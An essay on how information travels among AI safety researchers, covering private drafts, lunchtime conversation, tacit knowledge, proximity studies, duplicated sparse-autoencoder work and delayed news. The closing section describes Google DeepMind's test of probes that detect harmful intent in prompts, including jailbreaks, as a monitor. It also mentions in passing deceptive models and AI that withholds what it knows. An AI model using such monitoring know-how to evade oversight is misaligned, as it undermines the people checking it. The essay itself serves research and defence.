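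Unseen documents can also make one argument look like several. Suppose Lucía thinks there is a 20% chance that lie detectors are a dead end, or odds of 1 to 4. She then hears that three respected researchers have given up on them. She thinks each was three times as likely to do so if detectors are a dead end as if they aren't. If the three reached their views independently, she should multiply her odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which gives 27 to 4, or about 87%. But if the same private draft persuaded all three and they added nothing of their own, she has heard only one opinion. She should then multiply by 3 only once, which gives 3 to 4, or about 43%.

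She would probably drop the topic at 87% and might well continue at 43%. Tom can make the same mistake, but he is more likely to know about the draft, and if he has read it, he can judge the argument himself.

### What one reader found in governance drafts

A researcher interested in AI strategy heard that a fair amount of discussion was happening out of public view, including at OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed. These discussions often took a long time to turn into a book or paper, and participants kept some private for fear of spreading dangerous information. The researcher later gained access to a small sample of documents from these discussions.

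The papers all seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in technical safety could make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can do, both safe and competitive. If so, the main task for governance is to prevent a race to the bottom, in which developers skimp on safety to get ahead. But technical researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible amount of spending would be enough. In that case, governments might have to coordinate worldwide to limit or halt the development of such systems. A policy that made every company spend generously on safety would prevent a race to the bottom, but it could fail completely if spending weren't enough.

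The reader thought the sample was at least somewhat representative but asked others to check. One person said it matched their impression of governance researchers who weren't closely involved in technical work, except for the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That is limited confirmation, and technical researchers hadn't settled on the pessimistic view of safety costs either.

The governance researchers may also have had practical reasons for their focus. One participant put the chance of transformative general AI within 20 years at about 10%, and the chance of extreme global cooperation at about 5%. They wanted more work on such cooperation but were happy for many governance researchers to pursue likelier, less drastic policies and build credibility. Those forecasts are several years old and look low now, but one can doubt the drafts' assumption about costs and still think the work behind them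 was useful.

The obvious remedy was for technical researchers to tell their governance colleagues about their doubts, but the reader expected this to be hard. At least one person had quit a safety organisation partly because they had come to think the problem was too difficult, and another had privately admitted they had little idea how their work would contribute to safe, competitive AI. If a few such people spoke up, governance researchers might dismiss them as outliers. Another participant had a very different impression of what researchers privately believed, but thought the two of them couldn't settle the disagreement without discussing specific people, and nobody wanted to publish that evidence.

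The reader had at least exposed the mismatch without releasing the documents. A short public description of the assumption the documents shared was enough for outsiders to start questioning it.

### Whether the habits have changed

Most of this testimony is from around 2019, and there seems to be no study of how often AI safety researchers use private documents or group chats today. Private drafting hasn't disappeared, though. The fieldbuilder who searched for information on hiring in 2026 found much of it in unpublished documents. *Suggestion*, an undated request for better commenting tools on LessWrong, says that much intellectual work "languishes behind private Google Docs". The Effective Altruism Forum has also added a tool for importing finished drafts. In *You can now import posts directly from Google docs*, one user guesses that many people edit a post in a document, copy it to the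 forum and return to the document for larger changes.

Public activity is easier to document. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory from spring 2026, lists an AI Alignment Slack with channels for particular subjects and places. It calls this the largest real-time online community for people interested in AI safety and rates it "very active". The directory also lists a Telegram group with a channel for technical discussion. Lucía can presumably join both from Montevideo, which is better than waiting for papers. But a busy public channel may contain little of what senior researchers tell each other, and the directory doesn't cover private channels.

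Studies of public posts can't fill the gap either. Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, used AI to study what people in the field were arguing about. For the field's own discussion, they drew on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong, Twitter and Substack, so their analysis would miss an argument that took place only in a draft or a closed chat.

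Some of the discussion may have moved from documents to encrypted messages. One newspaper ran the Wall Street Journal investigation into the firings at OpenAI under a headline about Signal chats, which suggests that at least a few people were using them. Chats would probably be worse for outsiders than drafts, because an author can revise a Google Doc and publish it months later, but few people go back through hundreds of messages to write up what they learned.

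## What is learned through conversation and physical proximity

Many opinions in AI safety are never written up, even in a private draft. Researchers keep them to themselves or mention them over lunch at labs and shared offices, according to McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). McLean, a communications specialist at the research non-profit FAR.AI, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might lead to catastrophe, and what mistakes the field had made.

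The experts McLean asked disagreed more than he had expected, and more than he thought an outsider would guess. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Those opinions are old now, and some experts have surely changed their minds. McLean also chose people partly for their variety of opinion, which would make any field look divided. But he had to ask them to learn their views, because much of what they told him wasn't in the literature.

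### What people say but don't publish

In conversation, researchers share doubts about other people's work that they seldom put in a paper, since such criticism makes enemies and the paper is about something else. One interviewee, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, told McLean that infrabayesianism, parts of singular learning theory and John Wentworth's research were unlikely to help with safety. All three are theoretical approaches with public write-ups. A newcomer about to spend a year on one of them would want to hear both the criticism and the reply. Evan Hubinger agreed that the best work was now experimental, but defended older theoretical research on the grounds that no highly capable models had existed to experiment on.

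People probably mention failed attempts in conversation because it's easy to do. Someone from the non-profit in Tom's building can tell him over lunch in thirty seconds that better training data didn't fix the lie detectors, while writing that up properly might take a week. Tom can then ask about things she wouldn't have thought to include, such as whether she tried a larger model. She may also tell him which colleague spent the spring on the problem. Lucía can't look up that colleague, who has published nothing.

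*Big Picture AI Safety* put some of this talk online, but the write-up appeared one to four months after some of the interviews and a year after an early one.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, from December 2025, gives a better idea of what people in a shared office discuss. It describes a physicist's two weeks at ARC, which does unusually abstract safety research in the Constellation office in Berkeley. His tour guide told him that the building held 15 to 20 safety organisations, and he hadn't realised there were twenty in the world. He made a point of sitting at different tables, and most of the conversations he joined were about what people were working on.

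He also learned that ARC had changed direction. He knew it for its work on getting an AI to report what it "knows" but doesn't say. By 2025 it was trying to show that researchers could learn at least as much about a model by analysing its mechanism as by running it on many inputs. Testing might establish that a model misbehaves on fewer than one input in a million, but a model with billions of users may need a limit nearer 10⁻³⁰, and nobody can run enough tests to establish that. If misbehaviour required three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, multiplying those probabilities would establish the limit without running the tests.

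An ARC researcher had already explained all of this in a public blog post. The visitor had followed the field until about 2022, then got busy with his PhD and found that forum posts no longer held his attention. So the visit may have helped mainly by giving him a reason to catch up and people to explain things. This is one enthusiastic guest's account, and he mentions hearing about current work much more than about failures. His invitation also came through personal contact. He met a physicist affiliated with ARC at a workshop in New York, found that they had contacts in common, and later took the physicist out for pizza.

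Lunchtime talk can also spread bad ideas. Four of McLean's interviewees thought people in AI safety didn't think enough for themselves, and one suspected that many were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Eight called the field too insular. A remote researcher who misses these conversations may avoid some fashionable ideas, but working alone also limits feedback. Ajeya Cotra told McLean that a group's secrecy was a sign of weak results, partly because secretive groups get little feedback from people with other perspectives. Lucía also gets little feedback, though she hasn't chosen to be secretive.

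### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Some knowledge is hard to pass on in writing, even for people who want to share it. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that its holders have not written down, or cannot fully write down. *The TEA Set* (1974), the classic study of it by the sociologist Harry Collins, followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser.

In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. By the summer of 1971, Collins had located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff at length, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

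Nobody he spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed.

One reason is that the builders didn't know which details mattered. Years later, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave the example of a large, heavy capacitor. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but then the wire to the top electrode would be too long and the laser wouldn't work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

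Builders sometimes also insisted on details that didn't matter. One laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make. Meanwhile, a third had working electrodes that it had filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had working ones made from lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that a conversation between the right laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

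The laboratories didn't have that conversation, partly because they were competing. No one refused visitors outright, but some hosts answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The most advanced British laboratory was unusually willing to help. Among the other six, Collins found that in eight of the 15 possible pairs, the two laboratories hadn't heard of each other's lasers. None got in touch after he told them.

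Collins measured the transfer of knowledge unusually directly, because a laser either works or it doesn't. Of the 12 links through which the know-how travelled, 11 built on earlier exchanges or on direct or indirect acquaintance, and only one began with a letter to strangers. But he didn't separate the effect of contacts from the kind of people who had them, and the better-connected laboratories may also have been better at building lasers. The one Scottish laboratory had no particular friends in England and got its information from Americans who had trained under the same supervisor as one of its members, so nearness wasn't the deciding factor.

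Collins warned that the case was atypical because the field was new and the work was experimental. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he describes a similar problem with Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat them successfully, and he attributes at least part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

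Tom can benefit from hearing third-hand that a method failed, but to learn how to make a difficult method work, he probably needs to talk to someone who has done it rather than to a middleman.

### Neighbouring laboratories in Paris

People who want to collaborate often arrange to work near each other, so a simple comparison would mix the effects of proximity with those of shared interests. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) largely avoids this problem by studying laboratory moves forced by asbestos removal at Jussieu, a science campus in Paris. After France banned asbestos from public buildings, a separate agency spent 17 years clearing it from the campus. Laboratories had to move, often at short notice and with little say in where they went. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one.

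Using 39,527 papers published between 1980 and 2010, Catalini modelled the chance that laboratories *i* and *j* would publish together in year *t* as γ*ᵢⱼ* + δ*ₜ* + β*C*, plus a random error. *C* is 1 once a move has made the laboratories neighbours, and 0 otherwise. γ accounts for whatever made that pair likely to collaborate anyway, such as friendly directors, and δ for changes that affected the whole campus, so β is the effect of becoming neighbours.

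The chance that a pair of laboratories published together rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Since only 0.4% of pairs published together in an average year, Catalini describes this as making collaboration 3.5 times more likely. The increase took at least two years to appear. It was concentrated among laboratories that had worked on different topics and cited different literature, though for them it was only marginally significant. There was no clear effect for pairs with similar interests, perhaps because they already met at conferences and read the same journals.

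Separating two laboratories had no clear effect on whether they collaborated. Clancy concludes in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that being close matters for starting relationships, but much less once they exist. However, the separated laboratories began to cite different literature, even in the papers they wrote without each other. A researcher who leaves Berkeley might therefore keep her collaborators but gradually lose track of what they read. That isn't always bad, and Catalini suggests that laboratories that drift apart may later have more original ideas to combine.

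This is the best of the three studies at separating proximity from selection. Before the moves, neighbours were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than other pairs. During the moves, that advantage shrank to 14%, which was not statistically significant, presumably because the university had originally housed related laboratories together. The moves weren't random, and some laboratories may have influenced where they went, but collaboration didn't start rising before the pairs became neighbours.

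Catalini observed publications and references, though, not conversations. He also studied very short distances: two Jussieu laboratories were on average 170 metres apart. Where he knew which floor they were on, sharing a floor had roughly twice the effect of sharing a building. If such short distances matter this much, newcomers who move to Berkeley but don't get a desk in the right office may benefit less than they hope.

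### Ties and citations among mathematicians

*Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows* (Head, Li and Minondo, 2019) studied much longer distances, using 29,404 citations in mathematics papers. It compared each citing paper with others from the same year and narrow subject area that could have cited the same work but didn't. It then added 14 kinds of personal tie to the comparison, including past collaboration, working at the same university and having the same PhD supervisor.

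Accounting for the ties reduced the effect of being in a different country from 21% lower odds of a citation to 9%, and cut the effect of distance by about half. Much of the apparent effect of distance therefore comes from people not knowing each other. An average tie raised the odds of a citation by 80%, but from a very low base. In a larger sample, the chance that a paper cited any given other paper was about 9 in 100,000, which an 80% increase would raise to about 16 in 100,000.

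Personal ties mattered most for learning about recent or rarely cited papers. A remote researcher will hear about a famous result without them, but could easily miss a good paper published last month by a little-known author.

Head, Li and Minondo can't rule out selection, since people often choose co-authors, and to a degree supervisors, who like the same problems. They concede that a causal reading of their results requires a strong assumption. When they compared papers on even more closely matched subjects, the effect of an average tie fell from 80% to 46%, so shared interests explain some of the original figure and may explain more than this drop shows.

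A citation isn't proof of learning either, because mathematicians can cite friends out of politeness. However, they cited their supervisor's supervisor about three times as often as would otherwise be expected, and there was no sign that these older mathematicians did the same in return. Head and colleagues think this fits information passing from teachers to students, though it would also fit juniors flattering their seniors.

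With personal ties controlled for, distance no longer had a statistically significant effect after 2004, when the internet had made papers easy to find, but the ties themselves mattered as much as before.

### A field that publishes online

Mathematics after 2004 is probably the closest match for AI safety. Two of McLean's interviewees complained that a large fraction of safety research appears only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, without peer review. But anyone can read those posts quickly and without a university library, so for published research, Lucía's distance from Berkeley may matter little in itself. Not knowing anyone there is the bigger handicap, because nobody tells her which of this week's posts to read.

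The laser is a looser comparison. If the non-profit in Tom's building releases its code, Lucía can run an exact copy, whereas laser builders needed physical parts such as electrodes. She may still have to guess which settings matter when she tries the method on another model. Safety researchers can also help each other by video call, much as the laser builders used the telephone. If a lab keeps its code private, Lucía can't use it, and talking to someone who isn't allowed to describe it won't help much.

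If someone at lunch talks Tom out of a doomed project, he writes no paper about it and cites nobody, so the most useful thing he hears there would not appear in Catalini's data or the mathematicians' citations. Both studies could therefore miss a large part of the value of conversation, and neither can be used to estimate how large.

People who have left hubs can describe what they lost but can't measure it. One commenter on *Most EAs should probably not be living in high cost of …* suspected that their impact had dropped a lot after they returned to Melbourne from over four years in Oxford and London. They said conferences once or twice a year hadn't made up for the lost contacts and watercooler chats. The comment is about effective altruism in general, and someone who misses old friends may overestimate how useful those friends were.

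### Remote researchers and remote teams

Arguments about remote work in AI safety often confuse a lack of outside news with difficulty coordinating a team. Lucía, who works alone, has the first problem. A team spread across different cities may have plenty of news but has to work harder to agree on what to do next. An office would solve that team's problem even in a town with no other safety researchers.

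In *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a thread from around March 2023, a LessWrong staff member thought their team, then three people, could work remotely with "maybe only a 30-40% performance penalty" if it spent nearly all its time building website features, as a mature technology company does. This figure is easy to misread, because the team in fact spent much of its time working out what would help with AI safety at all, and the staff member thought being together mattered far more for that work.

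This number is a guess about an imaginary version of one small team, based partly on an earlier job at a technology company where remote work mostly made little difference. It concerns coordination, so it doesn't estimate how much less a remote researcher knows or achieves. The reasoning behind it is more useful than the number itself. A reply in *Do any AI alignment orgs hire remotely?* makes the same argument, that remote work is more of a hindrance the less "shovel-ready" the task is, because people have to talk more to define it.

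Others in these discussions thought employers should accept the drawbacks of remote work. One pointed out that willingness to move to London or San Francisco is a poor test of whether someone can do the research. *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?* adds that moving can destroy nearly all of a person's social capital. Lucía knows nobody in the field, and her friends in Montevideo can't help with her work on lie detectors, but they may be a good reason for her to stay.

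If Tom's non-profit hired Lucía remotely, her colleagues could tell her what they had heard at lunch, but the team would have to plan its work around her absence. How awkward that was would depend partly on the time difference. The commenter in Melbourne thought that living outside a hub but in the same time zone did less damage, since meetings were easier to schedule. Montevideo is four or five hours ahead of Berkeley, so Lucía's working day would overlap with Tom's for about half its length.

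## How missing information leads to duplicated and neglected work

Lucía might unknowingly repeat the non-profit's failed work on lie detectors, or she might avoid the subject because she wrongly assumes that Maya's lab is covering it. The duplication may come to light if both teams publish, but the neglect is much harder to document because there is no project for anyone to notice.

### How many problems twenty teams would cover

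A simple model shows how much duplication to expect when nobody knows what anyone else is doing. Suppose *N* teams each pick one problem at random from *M* equally promising ones. A given team misses a given problem with probability 1 − 1/*M*. Because the teams choose independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/*M*)ᴺ, so at least one picks it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ᴺ. Adding this up over all *M* problems gives the expected number that get at least one team:

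*M*(1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ᴺ)

| | Teams choose blindly | Teams coordinate fully |
|---|---|---|
| 20 teams choose among 40 problems | about 15.9 covered | 20 covered |
| 20 teams all favour the same 10 problems | about 8.8 covered | 10 covered |

In the first row, about four fewer problems get worked on because teams don't know what the others are doing. Roughly 12 teams have a problem to themselves, and the other eight share one with at least one other team. In the second row, telling every team what the others are doing would add only about one problem, because they would all still be choosing from the same ten. If they also considered the other 30, they would cover about seven more, even without knowing what the others had chosen. So following fashion can waste more effort than not knowing about other people's projects.

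These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has counted the teams or the problems in AI safety. Real teams choose problems that suit their skills and usually hear something about each other, and some problems matter far more than others. In the model, a second team on a problem adds nothing, which is often false in practice.

### Two papers on sparse autoencoders

In autumn 2023, two teams published very similar findings within weeks of each other. Both were trying to understand what happens inside language models, which is hard because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

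A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to separate the features again. It rewrites the model's internal activity, *x*, as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A basic SAE learns by minimising ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁, where *x̂* is its reconstruction of *x* and *c* lists how active each feature is. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and α sets the balance between them.

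In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reported that features found with sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than neurons. On 4 October, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported much the same. From the abstracts alone, it looks as if a lab and a group of outsiders wasted effort because neither knew about the other.

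Anthropic and the outside researchers could each have known the other's direction months before either paper came out. Anthropic had suggested this family of methods in a 2022 paper on superposition. Outside the company, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge shared slides in *Minor sparse coding update* on experiments they had run mostly in January and February 2023. Members of Cunningham's team partly replicated Sharkey's earlier results and posted interim reports. In May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) included a note called "Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning", signed by seven of the people who later wrote the October paper.

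The two teams were also in touch. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic paper, for comments on earlier versions of their paper. Bricken and colleagues thank four of the September paper's five authors, describe it as a "parallel investigation", and credit Sharkey's team with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still trying several approaches. It is unclear from the acknowledgements how early the teams saw each other's results, so some of the overlap may still have been avoidable.

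People without such contacts knew less. In the blog post *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, apparently written before the October paper, credwood complained that Anthropic had been "teasing" this research for a year while publishing results only on toy models. Such a reader knew what Anthropic was trying, but not whether it worked on a language model.

The two papers also differed in what they studied. Cunningham's team studied two public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and tested whether they could use the features to find what lets a model work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. They could change the model's answer with fewer edits than an older method needed. Bricken's team studied a tiny model with one layer and 512 neurons in much greater depth, training SAEs on eight billion data points and extracting up to 131,072 features. They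 cited Cunningham's September paper as a sign that the approach could work on somewhat larger models.

If missing information did waste anyone's time, it was probably that of outsiders who were trying that summer to train models without superposition. Anthropic had spent a significant amount of time on the same idea, and the October paper described how it failed. The training removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. The paper explains why with a neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron responds to one feature, the next word is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise equally likely to be any of three words, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it responds to two, there are always two equally likely words, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training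 favours the lower error, and therefore the neuron that responds to two unrelated features.

Researchers can also repeat work that has been public for years, and those in hubs can miss an old paper from another field as easily as remote researchers can. In the comments on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, a forum post about the September paper, a reader pointed out that most citations in the paper's introduction were to other AI safety teams. One author replied that he had searched the literature a fair bit, "though maybe not enough", and had found little beyond a 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues. But other researchers had used similar methods on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and one group had even used a sparse autoencoder.

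### What it costs to finish second

Even when two teams' overlapping work isn't wasted, the second to publish may lose credit. The best evidence on the size of this loss comes from structural biology, the study of proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these shapes. Scientists upload a structure at about the time they submit their paper, and the archive usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until publication. If a second team uploads a structure of the same or a very similar protein during that time, it has almost certainly finished without seeing the first team's result. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

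In one case, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but uploaded its structure a week later. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and Leiden's in the less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over the next five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's received 39.

On average, the losing paper received 21% fewer citations and was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, though it still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34% fewer. Winning wasn't random, but it was very hard to predict from the teams' experience and prestige, so losing probably caused most of the difference.

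Reputation also affected citations. A well-known lab that beat a little-known one took 65% of the citations, while a little-known lab that beat a well-known one took only 46%. If AI safety is similar, Lucía would gain less than Maya's lab by finishing first and lose more by finishing second.

Publishing second in AI safety may not be very similar to publishing second in structural biology. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on it adds less than a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper on a different model. Most of the citation penalty for publishing second came from journal placement, and citations differed by only 4% between papers in the same journal. Much AI safety research appears on forums, where no editor can turn it down for being second. But forum readers have limited time and may skip a post on a topic they think they have already read about.

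Researchers' fear of being scooped may do more harm than being scooped. The 822 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27%, but the true figure was about 3%. They also expected to lose 59% of their citations if scooped. In the same field, 80% of respondents said they rarely or never shared findings before journal publication. This secrecy makes two teams more likely to do the same work unknowingly. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* also links these fears to rushed results.

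### When a second attempt is worth making

Hill and Stein measured how much duplication hurts the researcher, but it may still benefit the field. In the SAE papers, for example, features found by only one team might have come from a quirk of its method. Bricken and colleagues were reassured to find features much like ones that a member of Cunningham's team had already reported in a different model, including one for German text and one for words in title case.

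Neel Nanda, who didn't work at Anthropic, then repeated the central experiment on an open-source model. In a comment that appears with the October paper, he confirmed that many features were interpretable. But more than half of his features almost never activated, and nearly all of these pointed in the same direction, which he couldn't interpret. Cunningham's team had used the same weights to detect a feature and to reconstruct it, whereas Bricken's had used separate sets. In Nanda's replication, the two sets ended up only moderately similar, which favours keeping them separate.

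Big labs also replicate other groups' results. When other groups announced two improved kinds of SAE in 2024, Anthropic replicated some of the claims before relying on them and confirmed that both kinds were significantly better than the standard one. Enthusiasm for SAEs has since fallen, but people still learned from these checks whether the published numbers were right.

Trying a hard problem twice can be sensible even if the first team is competent. Suppose each team has an independent 40% chance of solving a problem. A second team raises the chance that somebody solves it from 40% to 64%, a gain of 24 points, but it would add 40 points on an equally important problem that nobody else had tried. If each team's chance is only 10%, the second team adds nine points instead of ten, so almost nothing is lost. A second attempt helps only if the teams could fail for different reasons. If better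 training data can't fix lie detectors, Lucía will fail just as the non-profit did.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, makes a similar point about government AI safety institutes. She recommends that the British and American institutes share research agendas with their counterparts abroad to prevent unnecessary duplication, and suggests sharing preliminary results case by case. But she warns that avoiding duplication completely could create a research "monoculture", in which every institute pursues the same approach. Young fields in particular need several groups to check the same results.

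A second attempt is also useful when the first is private. Suppose Lucía tests lie detectors on a public model and finds that they fail in the way Maya's lab has already seen. Maya learns nothing new, but everyone outside the lab can now read and check the result. Nanda did something similar when he released two trained SAEs, his code and a tutorial, which let others study the method on an open model without Anthropic's help.

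It is hard to persuade people to do this when the first team gets most of the credit. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* describes a computer simulation in which rewarding only the first result led scientists to run smaller, less reliable studies. Larger rewards for second results reduced the harm. However, large rewards for negative results made studies smaller again, presumably because a small study is an easy way to get a negative result. Although this is only a simulation, anyone hoping to pay researchers for reporting failed attempts should probably check how thorough those attempts were.

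### Assuming that a lab has it covered

The opposite mistake, avoiding a problem on the assumption that someone else is working on it, is much less well documented. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from several years ago, says that "observing from afar" it is easy to imagine that many people are working on the safety of advanced AI. Its author had thought so too before seeing the field up close.

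A more recent misunderstanding prompted *PSA*, a LessWrong post of 12 June 2026 in which Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) announced that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later explained in a note on *PSA* that they had written it quickly after talking to someone who assumed that a large fraction of the safety community was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. They thought this mistake was common. Neither the post nor the note describes anyone dropping a particular project because of it.

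When the earlier model includes labs, deferring to them often seems reasonable. Suppose the 20 teams believe that labs are working on 10 of the 40 problems, and choose blindly among the other 30. The teams cover about 14.8 of those. If the labs really are working on all 10, the total number of problems covered is 24.8, compared with 21.9 if the teams had ignored the labs and chosen among all 40. If the labs are working on none of the 10, the total is 14.8 instead of 15.9. Deferring covers more problems as long as the labs are working on at least three of the 10.

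But the model treats all problems as equally important. People presumably expect labs to work on the problems that look most urgent, so when they're wrong, nobody works on those problems. The model also counts a problem as covered even if the lab never publishes what it learns. Besides finding out that Maya's lab has a team on lie detectors, Lucía needs to know what that team is trying and whether outsiders will ever see the results.

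### How many people work on alignment

Readers of *PSA* disagreed sharply with its count. The original list consisted of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the Berkeley group whose abstract work the visiting physicist described; probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before; and some people at universities or working independently. The authors later added parts of Google DeepMind and ended the list with two question marks. Both work on AI safety, yet they had initially left out people at one of the largest labs. Other readers suggested further additions, including a small team at MIRI.

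The larger disagreement was about what to count as direct work. The post classed evaluations of dangerous capabilities, policy and most work on current models as indirect. One commenter, who thought highly of ARC's research, estimated that "a few hundred people" were doing direct alignment work. That figure included research on supervising AI systems at tasks that are hard to check, on how training generalises, and on interpretability. The commenter thought such work could help with more powerful systems even if no single technique would work indefinitely.

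Others defended the narrower definition, arguing that what works on today's models may reveal little about superintelligent ones, and that people who set out to fix current models will be drawn to methods that depend on those models being weak. Another reader thought the post had conflated finding techniques that work however capable AI becomes with aligning only the earliest superintelligent systems. The second goal could be much easier, and those systems might then help align their successors. The same reader couldn't see why the list included DeepMind's work on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue opposing sides, but left out other research with similar limits.

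The two sides could agree about every person and project in the field and still produce very different counts. The authors more or less accepted this when they changed the title to say that almost nobody was "directly" working on "superintelligent alignment" and conceded that where to draw the line was debatable. Their main point still holds, since the person who prompted the post had the narrower work in mind. But a student who saw only the original title might conclude that research on making current models honest was neglected too, when it may employ a good share of the few hundred people.

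An outsider can't settle the argument by counting papers, because some of the relevant facts are unpublished. One commenter said that people who make commercial models more honest learn lessons about supervising AI but don't publish them. Another suspected that lab employees had private information about whether this work would carry over to superintelligence, but also had incentives that made their judgement harder to trust.

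In 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on its own team. The estimate was useful to people considering a career in the field because it showed how small the field was and where many of the jobs were. It would have been less useful to a researcher choosing an experiment, who needs to know what those 50 people have already tried.

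## How late news leads to outdated problem choices

A list of what other teams have tried soon goes out of date. Lucía might know of everyone who works on lie detectors and still start the wrong project, because her news about them is six months old.

A choice of project is outdated if the person would have chosen differently with information that others already had. If Lucía tries a method only because she hasn't heard why Maya's lab dropped it, her choice is outdated, even if the project succeeds. It wouldn't be outdated if she had read the lab's reasons and disagreed with them.

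### A formula for the cost of delay

Suppose well-informed researchers drop research directions at a steady rate, so that after a period *H*, the half-life, they have lost interest in half of the directions they once favoured. After a period *L*, they still favour a share 2^(−*L*/*H*) of them. Someone whose news arrives *L* late is choosing from the old list, and the share of it that is already outdated is

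1 − 2^(−*L*/*H*)

If research directions have a half-life of 18 months, a six-month lag makes about 21% of a remote researcher's options outdated, and a one-month lag about 4%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the half-life of a research direction in AI safety, and the percentages depend heavily on it.

| Half-life | News one month late | News six months late | News a year late |
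|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7% | 37% | 60% |
| 18 months | 4% | 21% | 37% |
| 36 months | 2% | 11% | 21% |

The formula also gives the share of her working time spent on dropped directions, provided she switches as soon as she hears. Her current direction was still in favour a time *L* ago, and the chance that it has fallen out of favour since is 1 − 2^(−*L*/*H*). With an 18-month half-life, she would spend about two and a half months a year on dropped directions if the lag were six months, and about two weeks a year if it were one month.

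In practice, research directions lose favour unevenly. Interest may hold for two years and then collapse within weeks of one influential report, so a lag in news can be harmless for most of that time and very harmful at the end. Work on a dropped direction can also still have value. But the most doubtful assumption is that the well-informed researchers were right to lose interest. Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025 is a useful case because outsiders can check many of the dates and most of the reasons.

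### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

After the two papers of autumn 2023, SAEs became what Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, later called a bit of a craze. The team's first progress update listed two main goals, scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

Nobody had a list of the true features inside a language model to compare an SAE's features with. Researchers could measure how well an SAE reconstructed the model's activity, but a score of 90% doesn't show whether the tool is good enough to catch a deceptive model. The DeepMind team reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with ambitious problems, they should already be able to do something useful that simpler tools couldn't. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results on 26 March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

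They chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that contain a jailbreak. The detector had to recognise harmful intent even when the prompt tricked the model into answering helpfully. It also had to work on unfamiliar prompts, because a monitor that recognises only the jailbreaks in its training data is of little use.

The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It takes the model's internal activity at a chosen point, a list of numbers *x*, and computes *w*·*x* + *b*, where the weights *w* and constant *b* are learned from labelled examples. It flags the prompt if the result is high enough. The team called this probe "dense" because it can use every number in *x*. An SAE probe does the same calculation with a handful of the SAE's features.

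The team expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a dense probe can fit any accidental pattern in the training data, while a probe with only a few meaningful features should have to rely on what those features mean.

The experiment used a chat model, Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and two others appeared only in the test. Some prompts instead looked dangerous but made an innocent request. For example, a training prompt might ask how many words a harmful passage contained, and a test prompt might ask for the passage in capital letters.

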